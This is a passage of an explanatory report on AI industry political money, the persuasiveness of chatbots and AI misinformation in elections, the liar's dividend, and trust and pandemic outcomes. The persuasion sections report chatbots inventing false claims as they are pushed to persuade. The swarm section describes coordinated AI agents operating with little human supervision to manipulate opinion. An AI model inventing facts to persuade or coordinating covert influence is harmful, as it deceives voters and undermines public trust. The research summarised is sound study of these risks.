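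Owners of newspapers and social media can influence what people read without donating to anyone. Musk owns the social network X, and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, owns *The Washington Post*. The clearest evidence of such effects comes from television. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared American towns where the cable company had added Fox News by 2000 with towns where it had not. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), they estimated that the channel raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. That could decide a close election but would not have prevented Paxton's defeat. Owners can also use a platform to bargain with governments, as Facebook did when it restricted news in Australia in 2021, and they could do the same to oppose an AI law.

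Companies may have the most leverage if governments cannot do without them. Suppose a country's army, tax office and hospitals all depend on one company's AI model. Even if the company did no lobbying, a regulator who found a serious flaw would hesitate to suspend the model, because that would also shut down those services. A government could reduce this leverage by keeping a second supplier ready, although that is harder when only a few companies can build the most advanced models.

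### Protected from the consequences

Bales argues that elites may ignore harms that barely affect them. This could explain why rich people might oppose useful rules. Suppose a safety rule would cost an AI company's owner $10 million and prevent a blackout that otherwise has a 1% chance of happening. The blackout would cost the public $5 billion, so the rule prevents an expected loss of $50 million and is worthwhile. But the owner has a generator and private doctors and would lose only $1 million in a blackout, so their expected loss is $10,000, far less than the cost of the rule.

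This works best for disasters that money can soften, such as a blackout or the failure of public hospitals. Nobody can buy protection from human extinction, so wealthy owners should have strong selfish reasons to prevent the worst outcomes. Some do fund efforts to get stricter rules. According to Sledge, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million.

Even so, self-interest would not make owners careful enough. An owner who considers only his own death ignores the deaths of everyone else. He may also think that a rival will build the same dangerous system if he doesn't, so that holding back would cost him money and hardly reduce the risk. But that problem comes from competition and would affect a company with a million small shareholders just as much.

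### Governments and voters can say no

The US government has recently shown that it can overrule rich AI companies. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats these interventions as a licensing system in practice, even though the president's order on AI testing disclaims any licensing requirement. But a well-connected company may find it easier to escape a power that officials use case by case than a published rule.

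Since 2 August 2026, EU law has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion. Donors to American campaigns cannot remove the officials who enforce this law, although companies can also lobby in Brussels.

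American voters also pushed back, much as Jedlička would expect. On 3 November they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Data centres hurt the industry's allies in other races. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown campaigned against data centres and won a Senate seat, although the cryptocurrency industry had spent $64 million to stop him.

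These votes are weaker evidence about safety rules. In a Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites, 70% of Americans opposed data centres in their area, mainly because of the environment and quality of life. People can see a data centre, but few know how a company tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. AI as a whole ranked only 29th of 39 issues in a survey of more than 6,000 people that Rogelberg reported in June. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that companies usually get their way on technical questions that voters ignore and often lose once the public pays attention. If he is right, money could have little effect on data centres and still shape the details of safety testing.

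### What would show that money changed a rule?

Donors choose candidates who already agree with them, so if lawmakers who received AI money voted for weaker rules, that alone would not show that the money influenced them. Researchers would need to test whether lawmakers whom the AI groups supported or threatened later diverged from similar lawmakers whom the groups left alone. Very close elections help, because a district where the AI-backed candidate barely won should resemble one where such a candidate barely lost. But there are only 68 seats and most are safe, so 2026 probably has too few close results to tell.

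The attack on Bores may offer a better test. If it deterred other state legislators, those who had planned AI safety bills should have dropped or softened them more often after Leading the Future named him as a target, especially where the network was likely to spend next. Successive drafts of a bill could show which clauses changed, and emails or testimony could show who asked for the changes and what they offered or threatened.

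The argument also requires that the lost rule would have made people safer. Suppose a rule would cut the annual chance of an AI disaster from 1% to 0.8%, and industry spending lowers the rule's chance of passing from 60% to 50%. The spending then adds 0.02 percentage points to the annual risk. If the spending only delays the rule by two years, the extra risk lasts for those two years, which would matter most if AI were becoming dangerous quickly.

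## How persuasive is AI-made misinformation, and how far does it spread?

AI has made false content cheap to produce. In experiments, a conversation with a chatbot changes political opinions more than an advertisement usually does, but few people discuss politics with chatbots, and most of the effect fades within months. AI-made content became much more common in campaigns between 2024 and 2026, though there is no good evidence that it decided an election.

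To change public opinion, someone has to produce a falsehood, people have to see it, and they have to believe it. The last two steps determine the size of the effect:

*average shift in opinion = share of people reached × shift per person reached × share of the shift that lasts*

Suppose a campaign's chatbot shifts its users' views by 10 points on a 100-point scale, but only 2% of voters use it, and a third of the shift lasts until election day. The average shift across all voters is 0.02 × 10 × ⅓, or about 0.07 points. An advertisement that reached 60% of voters and shifted their views by half a point would have a larger average effect, 0.1 points, if the shift faded equally fast. Producing more falsehoods does not increase the total effect unless more people see them or find them convincing.

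### Deliberate fakes

In January 2024, a political consultant used an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice to phone thousands of New Hampshire voters and discourage them from voting in a primary. Biden won the primary easily, but the calls showed how easy it has become to fake a politician's voice.

Finding an audience is hard, so some propagandists try to reach the readers of existing news outlets. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write articles in their names. They tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and some legitimate outlets published them. OpenAI says it detected and stopped the operation.

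Campaigns can also pay for an audience. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) that the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth more than $137 million by October 2026, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. One showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at a card that read "Death to America". The $137 million total does not measure misinformation, because an AI-generated advertisement may contain nothing false.

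Chatbots are not much help in spotting fakes. The Brennan Center for Justice tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. They consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had created themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a photograph is real may therefore get a confident wrong answer.

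### Automated accounts and recommendation systems

A false post on social media reaches few people unless the platform's recommendation algorithm promotes it. Propagandists have long used networks of fake accounts to make posts look popular, with mixed results. When the Russian Internet Research Agency ran such a campaign on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers later detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

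*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) argues that AI could make these campaigns much more effective. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep the same identities over time, coordinate towards a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work on several platforms at once. Older fake accounts often posted identical messages on the same schedule, which made them easy to detect. Agents in a swarm could each write in a different style. They could also test thousands of versions of a message and keep the ones that attract the most attention.

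A swarm's accounts could like one another's posts until the algorithm showed them to real people, who might then pass them on. The swarm could also make a claim more convincing, because people judge claims partly by how many others seem to believe them. If 100 people independently report that a polling station has closed, it probably has, but 100 reports from accounts controlled by one operator are no better evidence than a single report. Readers can't easily tell which they are seeing.

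Most of this is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues say the outcome depends on how platforms and governments respond. They report more limited activity so far. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The pro-Russian "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of rarely visited websites, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. The article gives no example of a fully autonomous swarm that changed public opinion.

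Platforms have mixed incentives to stop swarms. If users decide that most accounts are fake, they may leave, which would cost platforms advertising revenue. But fake accounts also inflate the engagement figures that bring in this revenue. Schroeder and colleagues therefore expect platforms to limit swarms without eliminating them.

### Errors that chatbots make unprompted

Chatbots can also mislead people when nobody intends it. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested the free versions of six chatbots in June 2026 on voting in ten American states. For each state, the test included 15 ordinary questions, such as how to register, and five leading questions based on false or misleading claims. Asking each question in English and Spanish produced 2,400 answers in total.

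In English, 12% of the answers to ordinary questions were outdated or wrong, and another 16% left out something a voter might need. Meta's chatbot, for example, twice gave the wrong date for election day. The best model, GPT-5.5, answered accurately and completely 89% of the time, and the worst 61%. The average across all six was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish. The chatbots did much better with the leading questions, and none endorsed the false claims in English more than 4% of the time. They seem to handle famous conspiracy theories better than recently changed deadlines. The researchers chose states with rule changes or disputes, so the error rate elsewhere may be lower.

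Other tests give very different error rates. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that Kevin Greene of Princeton University found chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote were mostly 92% to 95% accurate. But Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of answers to election questions contained at least one factual error.

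The length of the answers may explain part of the difference. If each claim has a 96% chance of being right, and errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has a 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, chance of being entirely right. About a third of such answers would contain an error, even though only 4% of the claims were wrong.

Chatbots also sometimes repeat propaganda. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, wrote 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. In July they put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The search engines left a false story unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, because sometimes all the relevant links repeated it. The AI summaries that now appear above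 search results failed more often than the ordinary links.

In August 2025, NewsGuard found that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). The failure rate in the NPR test was lower, at about 25%, so chatbots may have improved, but the two tests used different questions and sets of chatbots.

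Many more people read AI search summaries than ask chatbots about elections. Only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the midterms, while de la Fuente and colleagues report that 60% read AI summaries of search results. These summaries appear whether or not people ask for them, and Google does not let users turn them off. Voters can check an answer on their state's official election website, but the States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 AI answers and found that the platforms directed voters to these sites less than half the time.

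### How much can a chatbot change someone's mind?

AI-written arguments can persuade people even without a conversation. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, showed this in three experiments with 4,829 people, on subjects including a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons.

In a study published in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots campaign for candidates in real elections. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans stated their preference, exchanged three rounds of messages with a randomly assigned chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and stated their preference again. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. This was about four times the effect of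 advertisements tested in earlier elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump.

The effects were larger in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants), where the chatbots shifted opposing voters by about 10 points. This is a shift on a rating scale, not the share of voters who changed sides, so someone who moved from 10 to 20 would still oppose the candidate. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. That may have made them more resistant than unsuspecting voters, although unsuspecting voters could also end the conversation.

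*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*) tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British adults, covering 707 political issues rather than candidates. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a control group, a conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions by about 9 points, while a 200-word message from the same model shifted them by 6.1. A smaller American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but the British experiments were large enough to detect much smaller differences.

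A model's later training affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power to build a model would make it 1.6 points more persuasive, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. With extra training in persuasion, a model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the weaker version of GPT-4o. Propagandists therefore do not need the most advanced AI. Tailoring arguments to each person added only about 0.4 points, although many people have feared this tactic since the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the use of Facebook data in campaigns.

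Newer models can be more persuasive than human experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters who had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters. Its advantage came from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote nearly 300 almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

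These effects fade. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect Lin and colleagues found in the United States remained after a month. For GPT-4o in the British experiments, the share was 36% to 42%. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to nothing detectable. A single conversation in January would therefore have little influence on a vote in November.

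### Why persuasive chatbots are often wrong

Chatbots persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and some of it is false. In the 2025 British experiments, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. But the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%, so a participant would have read nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of about two.

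David Rand, a senior author of both December 2025 studies, suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them. The false claims don't seem more convincing than the true ones. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Misinformation seems to be a by-product of persuasion, so a campaign could spread a great deal of it without meaning to lie. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by an estimated 16 points, or 26 among people who initially disagreed, and 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

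People cannot easily protect themselves by noticing the errors. In the 2026 study, participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of its claims were inaccurate. People may be harder to persuade if they distrust the source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting misconceptions about economics when people saw it as politically biased.

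### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Persuasive AI can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. A chatbot then argued against that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted for at least two months. Many psychologists had thought that people held such beliefs to meet emotional needs and that facts would do little to change their minds.

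In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with a chatbot still reduced conspiracy beliefs when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. The arguments themselves therefore seem to have changed people's minds, rather than a belief that machines are objective. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* that AI-written warnings made people less confident in false election rumours, both immediately and at a later follow-up.

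However, the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and a committed believer may never choose to argue with a chatbot. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a later paper by Costello and colleagues, reports that AI can also do the reverse. The effect on society will depend partly on which kind of conversation is more common. Popular chatbots currently reject well-known election conspiracy theories, so ordinary use probably corrects more of these beliefs than it creates, but someone could train a small model to promote them.

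### Elections from 2024 to 2026

Dozens of countries held national elections in 2024, and many commentators had predicted that deepfakes would be widespread. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examined 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections and found that half involved no attempt to deceive. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI, for example by editing a real video or giving it a false caption.

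Romania had the most serious case of suspected manipulation. In December 2024, its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after the intelligence services reported a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, who had unexpectedly come first. The published evidence did not show how many votes the campaign won him or whether it needed generative AI.

AI played a larger part in the American midterms of November 2026, at least in campaign advertising, but it is too early to say how much it affected the results. Campaigns spent $137 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising in general shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. To measure the effect of fakes, researchers would need to compare voters who saw them with similar voters who didn't. Even then, fakes on one side might partly cancel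 out fakes on the other.

### Are the fears exaggerated?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. The internet already contained far more misinformation than anyone could read, so they expected more of it to have little effect. Demand limits how far it spreads. Most people pay little attention to politics and get their news from mainstream outlets, while a small minority look for false stories that fit what they already believe. In 2016, 1% of the American Twitter users in one large study accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources.

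Simon and colleagues also doubted that better fakes would matter much. People who want to believe a story often accept a crude fake, and more realistic fakes still have to reach other people before they can persuade them. They expected personalised messages to make little difference too, because earlier research had found that political targeting had only small effects.

Newer evidence supports much of this. Personalisation added less than half a point to the persuasive effect in the British experiments. People changed their minds after long conversations, but they were paid to take part, and both Hackenburg teams say that getting people's attention is a major obstacle outside a study. Few Americans asked chatbots about the midterms.

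The argument is weaker where people receive misinformation without looking for it. Someone who reads a wrong AI summary usually wanted a correct answer, so low demand for falsehoods does not protect them. The Iranian operatives likewise reached readers who had chosen a legitimate news outlet. Conversational AI in 2026 is also considerably more persuasive than anything researchers tested in 2023.

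AI assistants that people already use for work or shopping could have the most influence, because their owners do not have to attract an audience. Suppose an assistant talked about politics with half of all voters and shifted each by 2 points, and a third of that shift lasted. The lasting shift would average 0.33 points across all voters, about five times that of the campaign chatbot that persuaded far more strongly but reached only 2% of them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in the 2026 study that AI companies could gain this kind of power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A few wealthy owners could then influence public opinion without buying a newspaper or funding a campaign. Regular conversations might also renew an effect that would otherwise fade, but researchers have not yet tested this.

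## Does misinformation make people trust each other and institutions less?

Misinformation can lower trust even if nobody believes it, because people who know that convincing fakes exist may start to doubt true reports. In a large experiment with a German newspaper, the effect on trust was small, and readers responded by using the paper more. Surveys show a much bigger gap in trust between people who prefer social media for news and people who prefer traditional outlets, but much of that gap may exist because distrustful people choose social media.

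### Doubting what is true

As AI-made advertisements spread before the American midterms, experts worried that voters would start to doubt real footage as well as fall for fakes (Walker, 2026, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*).

General suspicion is a poor defence as long as most information is true. Suppose 5 of every 100 videos someone watches are fake. If she believes all of them, she is wrong 5 times. If a warning about deepfakes makes her reject a fifth of all videos at random, she will on average reject 1 fake and 19 genuine videos. She still believes the other 4 fakes, so she is wrong 23 times. Suspicion helps only if she rejects mainly fakes, and most people find it hard to tell which videos are fake.

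Fear of misinformation could damage trust more than misinformation does. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of lessons in AI literacy, notes that people see false information online less often than is commonly assumed, although many worry about it.

### An experiment with a German newspaper

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested what happens when people learn how good AI fakes are. They ran an experiment in February and March 2025 with 17,199 readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily. Half saw three pairs of pictures and were asked which were AI-generated. The other half saw similar pictures and were asked in which countries they were taken. Readers got 28% of the answers right in the AI quiz, compared with 88% in the other quiz.

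Concern about misinformation rose by about 0.3 standard deviations among readers who took the AI quiz (a standard deviation measures how much answers vary between people). These readers also trusted every news source slightly less, by an average of 0.05 standard deviations in the 2026 results and 0.1 in the version that Campante and colleagues released in 2025. Their trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, the newspaper that had sent them the quiz, fell by about 0.02 points from 2.91, on a scale with a maximum of 3.

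But over the next three days, the same readers' visits to the newspaper's website rose by 2.5% relative to the control group. After five months, about 4% of the control group had cancelled their subscriptions, and the rate was roughly a third lower among those who had taken the AI quiz.

Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers care how reliable a source is compared with the alternatives. To simplify, suppose 5% of a newspaper's stories and 10% of the posts in a social-media feed are wrong. If AI raises these figures to 8% and 20%, a sensible reader will trust both sources less. But the gap between them has grown from 5 percentage points to 12, so she has more reason to read the newspaper.

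This is relevant to the argument about catastrophe because, in an emergency, what people do with information from an authority matters more than how they would rate it in a survey.

The result may not apply to everyone. About 94% of the participants subscribed to the paper and already trusted it almost completely, and the increase in visits came from its heavy readers. Someone who trusts no news source has none to rely on as fakes become more common. The drop in trust may also be brief. When the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people in February 2026, they found no lasting effect on trust or on concern about misinformation.

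### The liar's dividend

The doubt that fakes create helps people who have something to hide. A politician recorded taking a bribe can say that AI made the recording, and this claim becomes more plausible with every deepfake the public hears about. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen included this effect, called the liar's dividend, among the harms of AI. Companies can also try this defense. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers suggested in court that recorded remarks by Elon Musk might be deepfakes, but the judge rejected the argument.

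For *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments on more than 15,000 American adults to test whether it works for politicians to dismiss true stories as misinformation. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive. The researchers then randomly varied how the politician appeared to respond. In some versions he said nothing, and in others he falsely called the story misinformation, either by stressing how hard it is to know what is true or by accusing his opponents of a smear.

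When people had read about the scandal, both kinds of lie raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations. In the first experiment, 44% of participants said they would not support a politician who stayed silent, but only 32% to 34% said so about one who called the story fake. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable towards the politician.

When people had seen the scandal on video, calling the genuine video a deepfake did not help the politician in three of four tests. The exception was the attack on opponents tested in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger than usual. The term "liar's dividend" came from worries about deepfakes, but the tactic worked best against plain text, which people have always been able to make up.

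It is less clear that AI makes the tactic more effective. Claiming that a story was misinformation won politicians more support than apologising, but it was not reliably better than simply denying the story, which they could do long before AI. The lies also had no significant effect on trust in the media compared with silence. That could be because trust was already so low, with only 23% to 33% of the comparison groups saying they trusted the media. Each participant also saw very few such claims, so the experiments don't show what effect years of exposure would have.

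The finding about video is the most likely to be out of date. Schiff and colleagues collected their data in 2021 and 2022, when few people had seen a convincing AI-generated video. If viewers now think anyone could make one, a real video may be as easy to dismiss as a written report was then.

A case from Sudan suggests that the public may still reject false claims that a real recording was made by AI. In July 2023, during the civil war, the politician Mubarak Ardol said that AI had produced an authentic leaked recording of him. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) analysed 105 of the most-liked comments on his statement and found that 91% distrusted it and 2% believed him. Many commenters pointed to inside jokes and overlapping voices that they thought AI could not imitate. AI has improved since, so that reasoning would be less reliable today.

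Commenters were also sceptical of a recording that really was AI-generated, in which the head of Sudan's army appeared to plan an attack on civilians. About 82% of the comments distrusted the post, but only a tenth of the reasons Mohamed identified in them involved AI. More often, people defended the army or objected to the journalist who had shared the recording. Some thought it was genuine and that the plan made military sense. The sceptics were right largely because doubting the recording suited their side, and the same habit would lead them to reject genuine recordings that didn't. Popular comments on social media are a poor guide to what most Sudanese people think.

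### Hostile posts and hostile feelings

Misinformation might also reduce trust between people by making political opponents seem dangerous or contemptible. Most of the experimental evidence on this comes from studies that changed people's social-media feeds, and the results conflict.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski et al., 2024) found an effect by targeting hostile posts directly. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds. An AI model flagged posts that expressed, for example, hatred of the other party or support for political violence, which made up about a tenth of an average feed. For a week, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for some participants and added about 11 a day for others.

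Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated it 2.1 points warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 points colder. The researchers say each change is about as large as three years of the long-term growth in hostility between American parties. Most participants did not notice that the extension had affected their experience on X.

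Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election tested two changes to users' feeds, and neither affected polarisation. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the number of posts that users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Another experiment showed users posts in chronological order instead of one chosen by an algorithm. Piccardi and colleagues add that earlier attempts to show people more content from the other side had reduced polarisation in one case and increased it in another.

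The results may differ because the experiments changed different things. A user who sees fewer posts from her own side loses friendly posts as well as hostile ones, and a chronological feed can contain as much abuse as any other. Hostile content may cause the damage, and only the experiment on X specifically reduced it. But the true effect on X could be very small. The statistical range for the effect of reducing hostile posts ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

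If the effect is real, propagandists could exploit it without lying. The swarms of automated accounts that Schroeder and colleagues describe could spread genuine but infuriating posts, and about 11 a day would match the experiment. Platforms could use the same kind of AI model to rank those posts lower. Hostility between parties is also only one part of social cohesion.

### Does distrust come first?

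Surveys seem to show a much larger effect. In 2022 Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on living and working conditions, asked people where they preferred to get their news and how much they trusted institutions, on a scale from 1 to 10. *Trust in institutions continues to fall in EU* reports that trust averaged 3 among those who preferred social media and 4.2 among those who preferred traditional media. The agency concluded that misinformation on social media was partly responsible for a decline in trust.

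The correlation does not establish this, because distrust can also lead people to social media. Someone who thinks that newspapers lie for the government will look for news elsewhere. Suppose that social media has no effect on trust at all. In a group of 100 people, 80 are fairly trusting and rate institutions at 4.5, while 20 are distrustful and rate them at 2. If 8 of the trusting people and 12 of the distrustful ones prefer social media, the averages are

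*social media: (8 × 4.5 + 12 × 2) ÷ 20 = 3.0*

*traditional media: (72 × 4.5 + 8 × 2) ÷ 80 = 4.25*

This is almost exactly the gap that Eurofound found, and people's choice of news source explains all of it.

Misinformation may make people less trusting, and distrust may also lead people to misinformation. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* describes a theory of "reinforcing spirals", in which people choose content that fits their views, and that content then changes their views and what they choose next. For example, a person who was mildly suspicious of the government could become very suspicious. The theory allows for spirals that stop or reverse, so it does not imply that everyone who uses social media ends up distrustful.

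Money troubles could also explain part of the pattern. Eurofound's *Trust in national institutions is falling* (2022) reports that trust in national governments fell by nearly a quarter between spring 2020 and spring 2022, while the share of respondents who had difficulty making ends meet rose from 47% to 53%. In the 2025 survey, people on low incomes rated their trust in their government at 3.1 and people on high incomes at 4.1, according to Eurofound (2026). That gap is almost as large as the one between the two kinds of news audience. Low earners also trusted other people less, at 4.3 compared with 5.7.

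Young adults tend to rely on social media for news more than older people do, but in 2025 they reported the highest trust in both their governments and the EU. If social media lowered trust as much as the raw gap suggests, something else about being young would have to more than make up for it.

Eurofound recruits most new respondents to its survey through social media advertisements, so the sample does not represent the whole population. But many people answer the survey year after year, so researchers could check whether their trust fell before or after they switched to social media.

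The long-term trend is also less alarming than the recent one. Eurofound's *Trust matters* finds no overall decline in political social cohesion in Europe over the past 20 years, which cover almost the entire history of social media. Voting and protest have stayed stable in most regions. But steady turnout can hide a loss of trust, because people can vote against a government they distrust.

### Inequality and conspiracy beliefs

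The risks from AI-driven inequality and misinformation would reinforce each other if inequality made people more receptive to falsehoods. The best evidence concerns conspiracy theories. *The impact of economic inequality on conspiracy beliefs* (Salvador Casara, Suitner and Jetten, 2021) examined whether people in unequal societies believe more of them. According to Basic Income Today's *Study finds economic inequality promotes belief in conspiracy theories*, the research supports a link, and the main connection seems to be a feeling that society is breaking down.

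Salvador Casara (2022), in *Economic inequality and conspiracy theories*, argues that extreme inequality weakens the social fabric, and that people who sense this, a feeling psychologists call anomie, become more inclined to think in terms of conspiracies. A conspiracy theory at least offers an explanation for why life has become unfair and who is to blame.

Comparisons between countries have the same weakness here as in the research on trust, but experiments avoid it. *How does economic inequality shape conspiracy theories* describes a survey of 300 Chinese residents and three experiments with 160 to 210 participants each. In the experiments, the researchers made an imaginary society or China seem more or less unequal. Participants who perceived more inequality were more inclined to believe that the rich were conspiring, apparently because they thought less of rich people's morals. In the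 last experiment, perceived inequality also predicted belief in conspiracies by the poor, and anomie explained that link. Inequality might therefore also turn people against fellow citizens who have no power.

The experiments were small, and they changed only what people thought about inequality. So a slow fall in labour's share of income might have no such effect if few people noticed it, while news about a handful of AI billionaires could have a large one. Some suspicions about the rich are also at least partly correct, such as the belief that AI investors secretly fund political campaigns. Researchers who count every such suspicion as a false belief will overstate how gullible inequality makes people.

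Poverty may matter more than the gap between rich and poor, as Sommet found for well-being. *The Interplay Between Economic Hardship, Anomie, and Conspiracy Beliefs* (Hattersley, Skipper and colleagues, 2025) examines hardship and conspiracy theories that blame immigrants for a country's problems. According to PsyPost's *Worsening economic conditions fuel anti-immigrant conspiracy beliefs and support for violence*, a deteriorating economy strengthened both the beliefs and support for violence. If AI put many people out of work, it could have this effect even if nobody grew rich from it.

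## Do distrust and false information make pandemics and climate change worse?

Countries where people trusted one another had fewer Covid-19 infections, which is some of the best evidence that weak social cohesion makes a disaster worse. But these countries also differ from others in many other ways, so trust may not be the cause. Misleading stories about vaccines probably discouraged some Americans from getting vaccinated, though the most widely read of these stories reported a real death. It is harder to tell whether misinformation has delayed climate policy, because people also oppose that policy over cost and fairness.

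### Trust and infections in 177 countries

Quarantine and vaccination depend on public cooperation, so any effect of trust should be easier to see in a pandemic than in most other disasters. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) looked for this effect in 177 countries between January 2020 and September 2021.

They estimated how many people in each country caught the virus and what share of infected people died. They adjusted these figures for age, season and other conditions that governments mostly can't change, then tested 28 other indicators, one at a time, to see which predicted the remaining differences between countries. They measured interpersonal trust as the share of people who said in the World Values Survey that most people can be trusted. For trust in government, they combined two international surveys of people's confidence in it.

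Countries with more interpersonal trust or more trust in government had fewer infections. Denmark ranks above about three-quarters of countries on these measures. If trust caused the difference in infections, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of interpersonal trust would have reduced infections worldwide by 40% (uncertainty range 24% to 51%). Raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have reduced them by 13% (6% to 18%).

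Neither kind of trust predicted the share of infected people who died. This is plausible, since a patient's age and medical care should matter more at that point than what they think of their neighbours. But fewer infections would still mean fewer deaths. By the researchers' estimates, the world had 433 infections per 1,000 people, and 3.4 of every 1,000 infections were fatal. If that fatality rate stayed the same, the effect of higher interpersonal trust would be

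*before: 433 × 0.0034 ≈ 1.5 deaths per 1,000 people*

*after: 433 × 0.597 × 0.0034 ≈ 0.9 deaths per 1,000 people*

In a world of almost 8 billion people, the difference is between four and five million lives.

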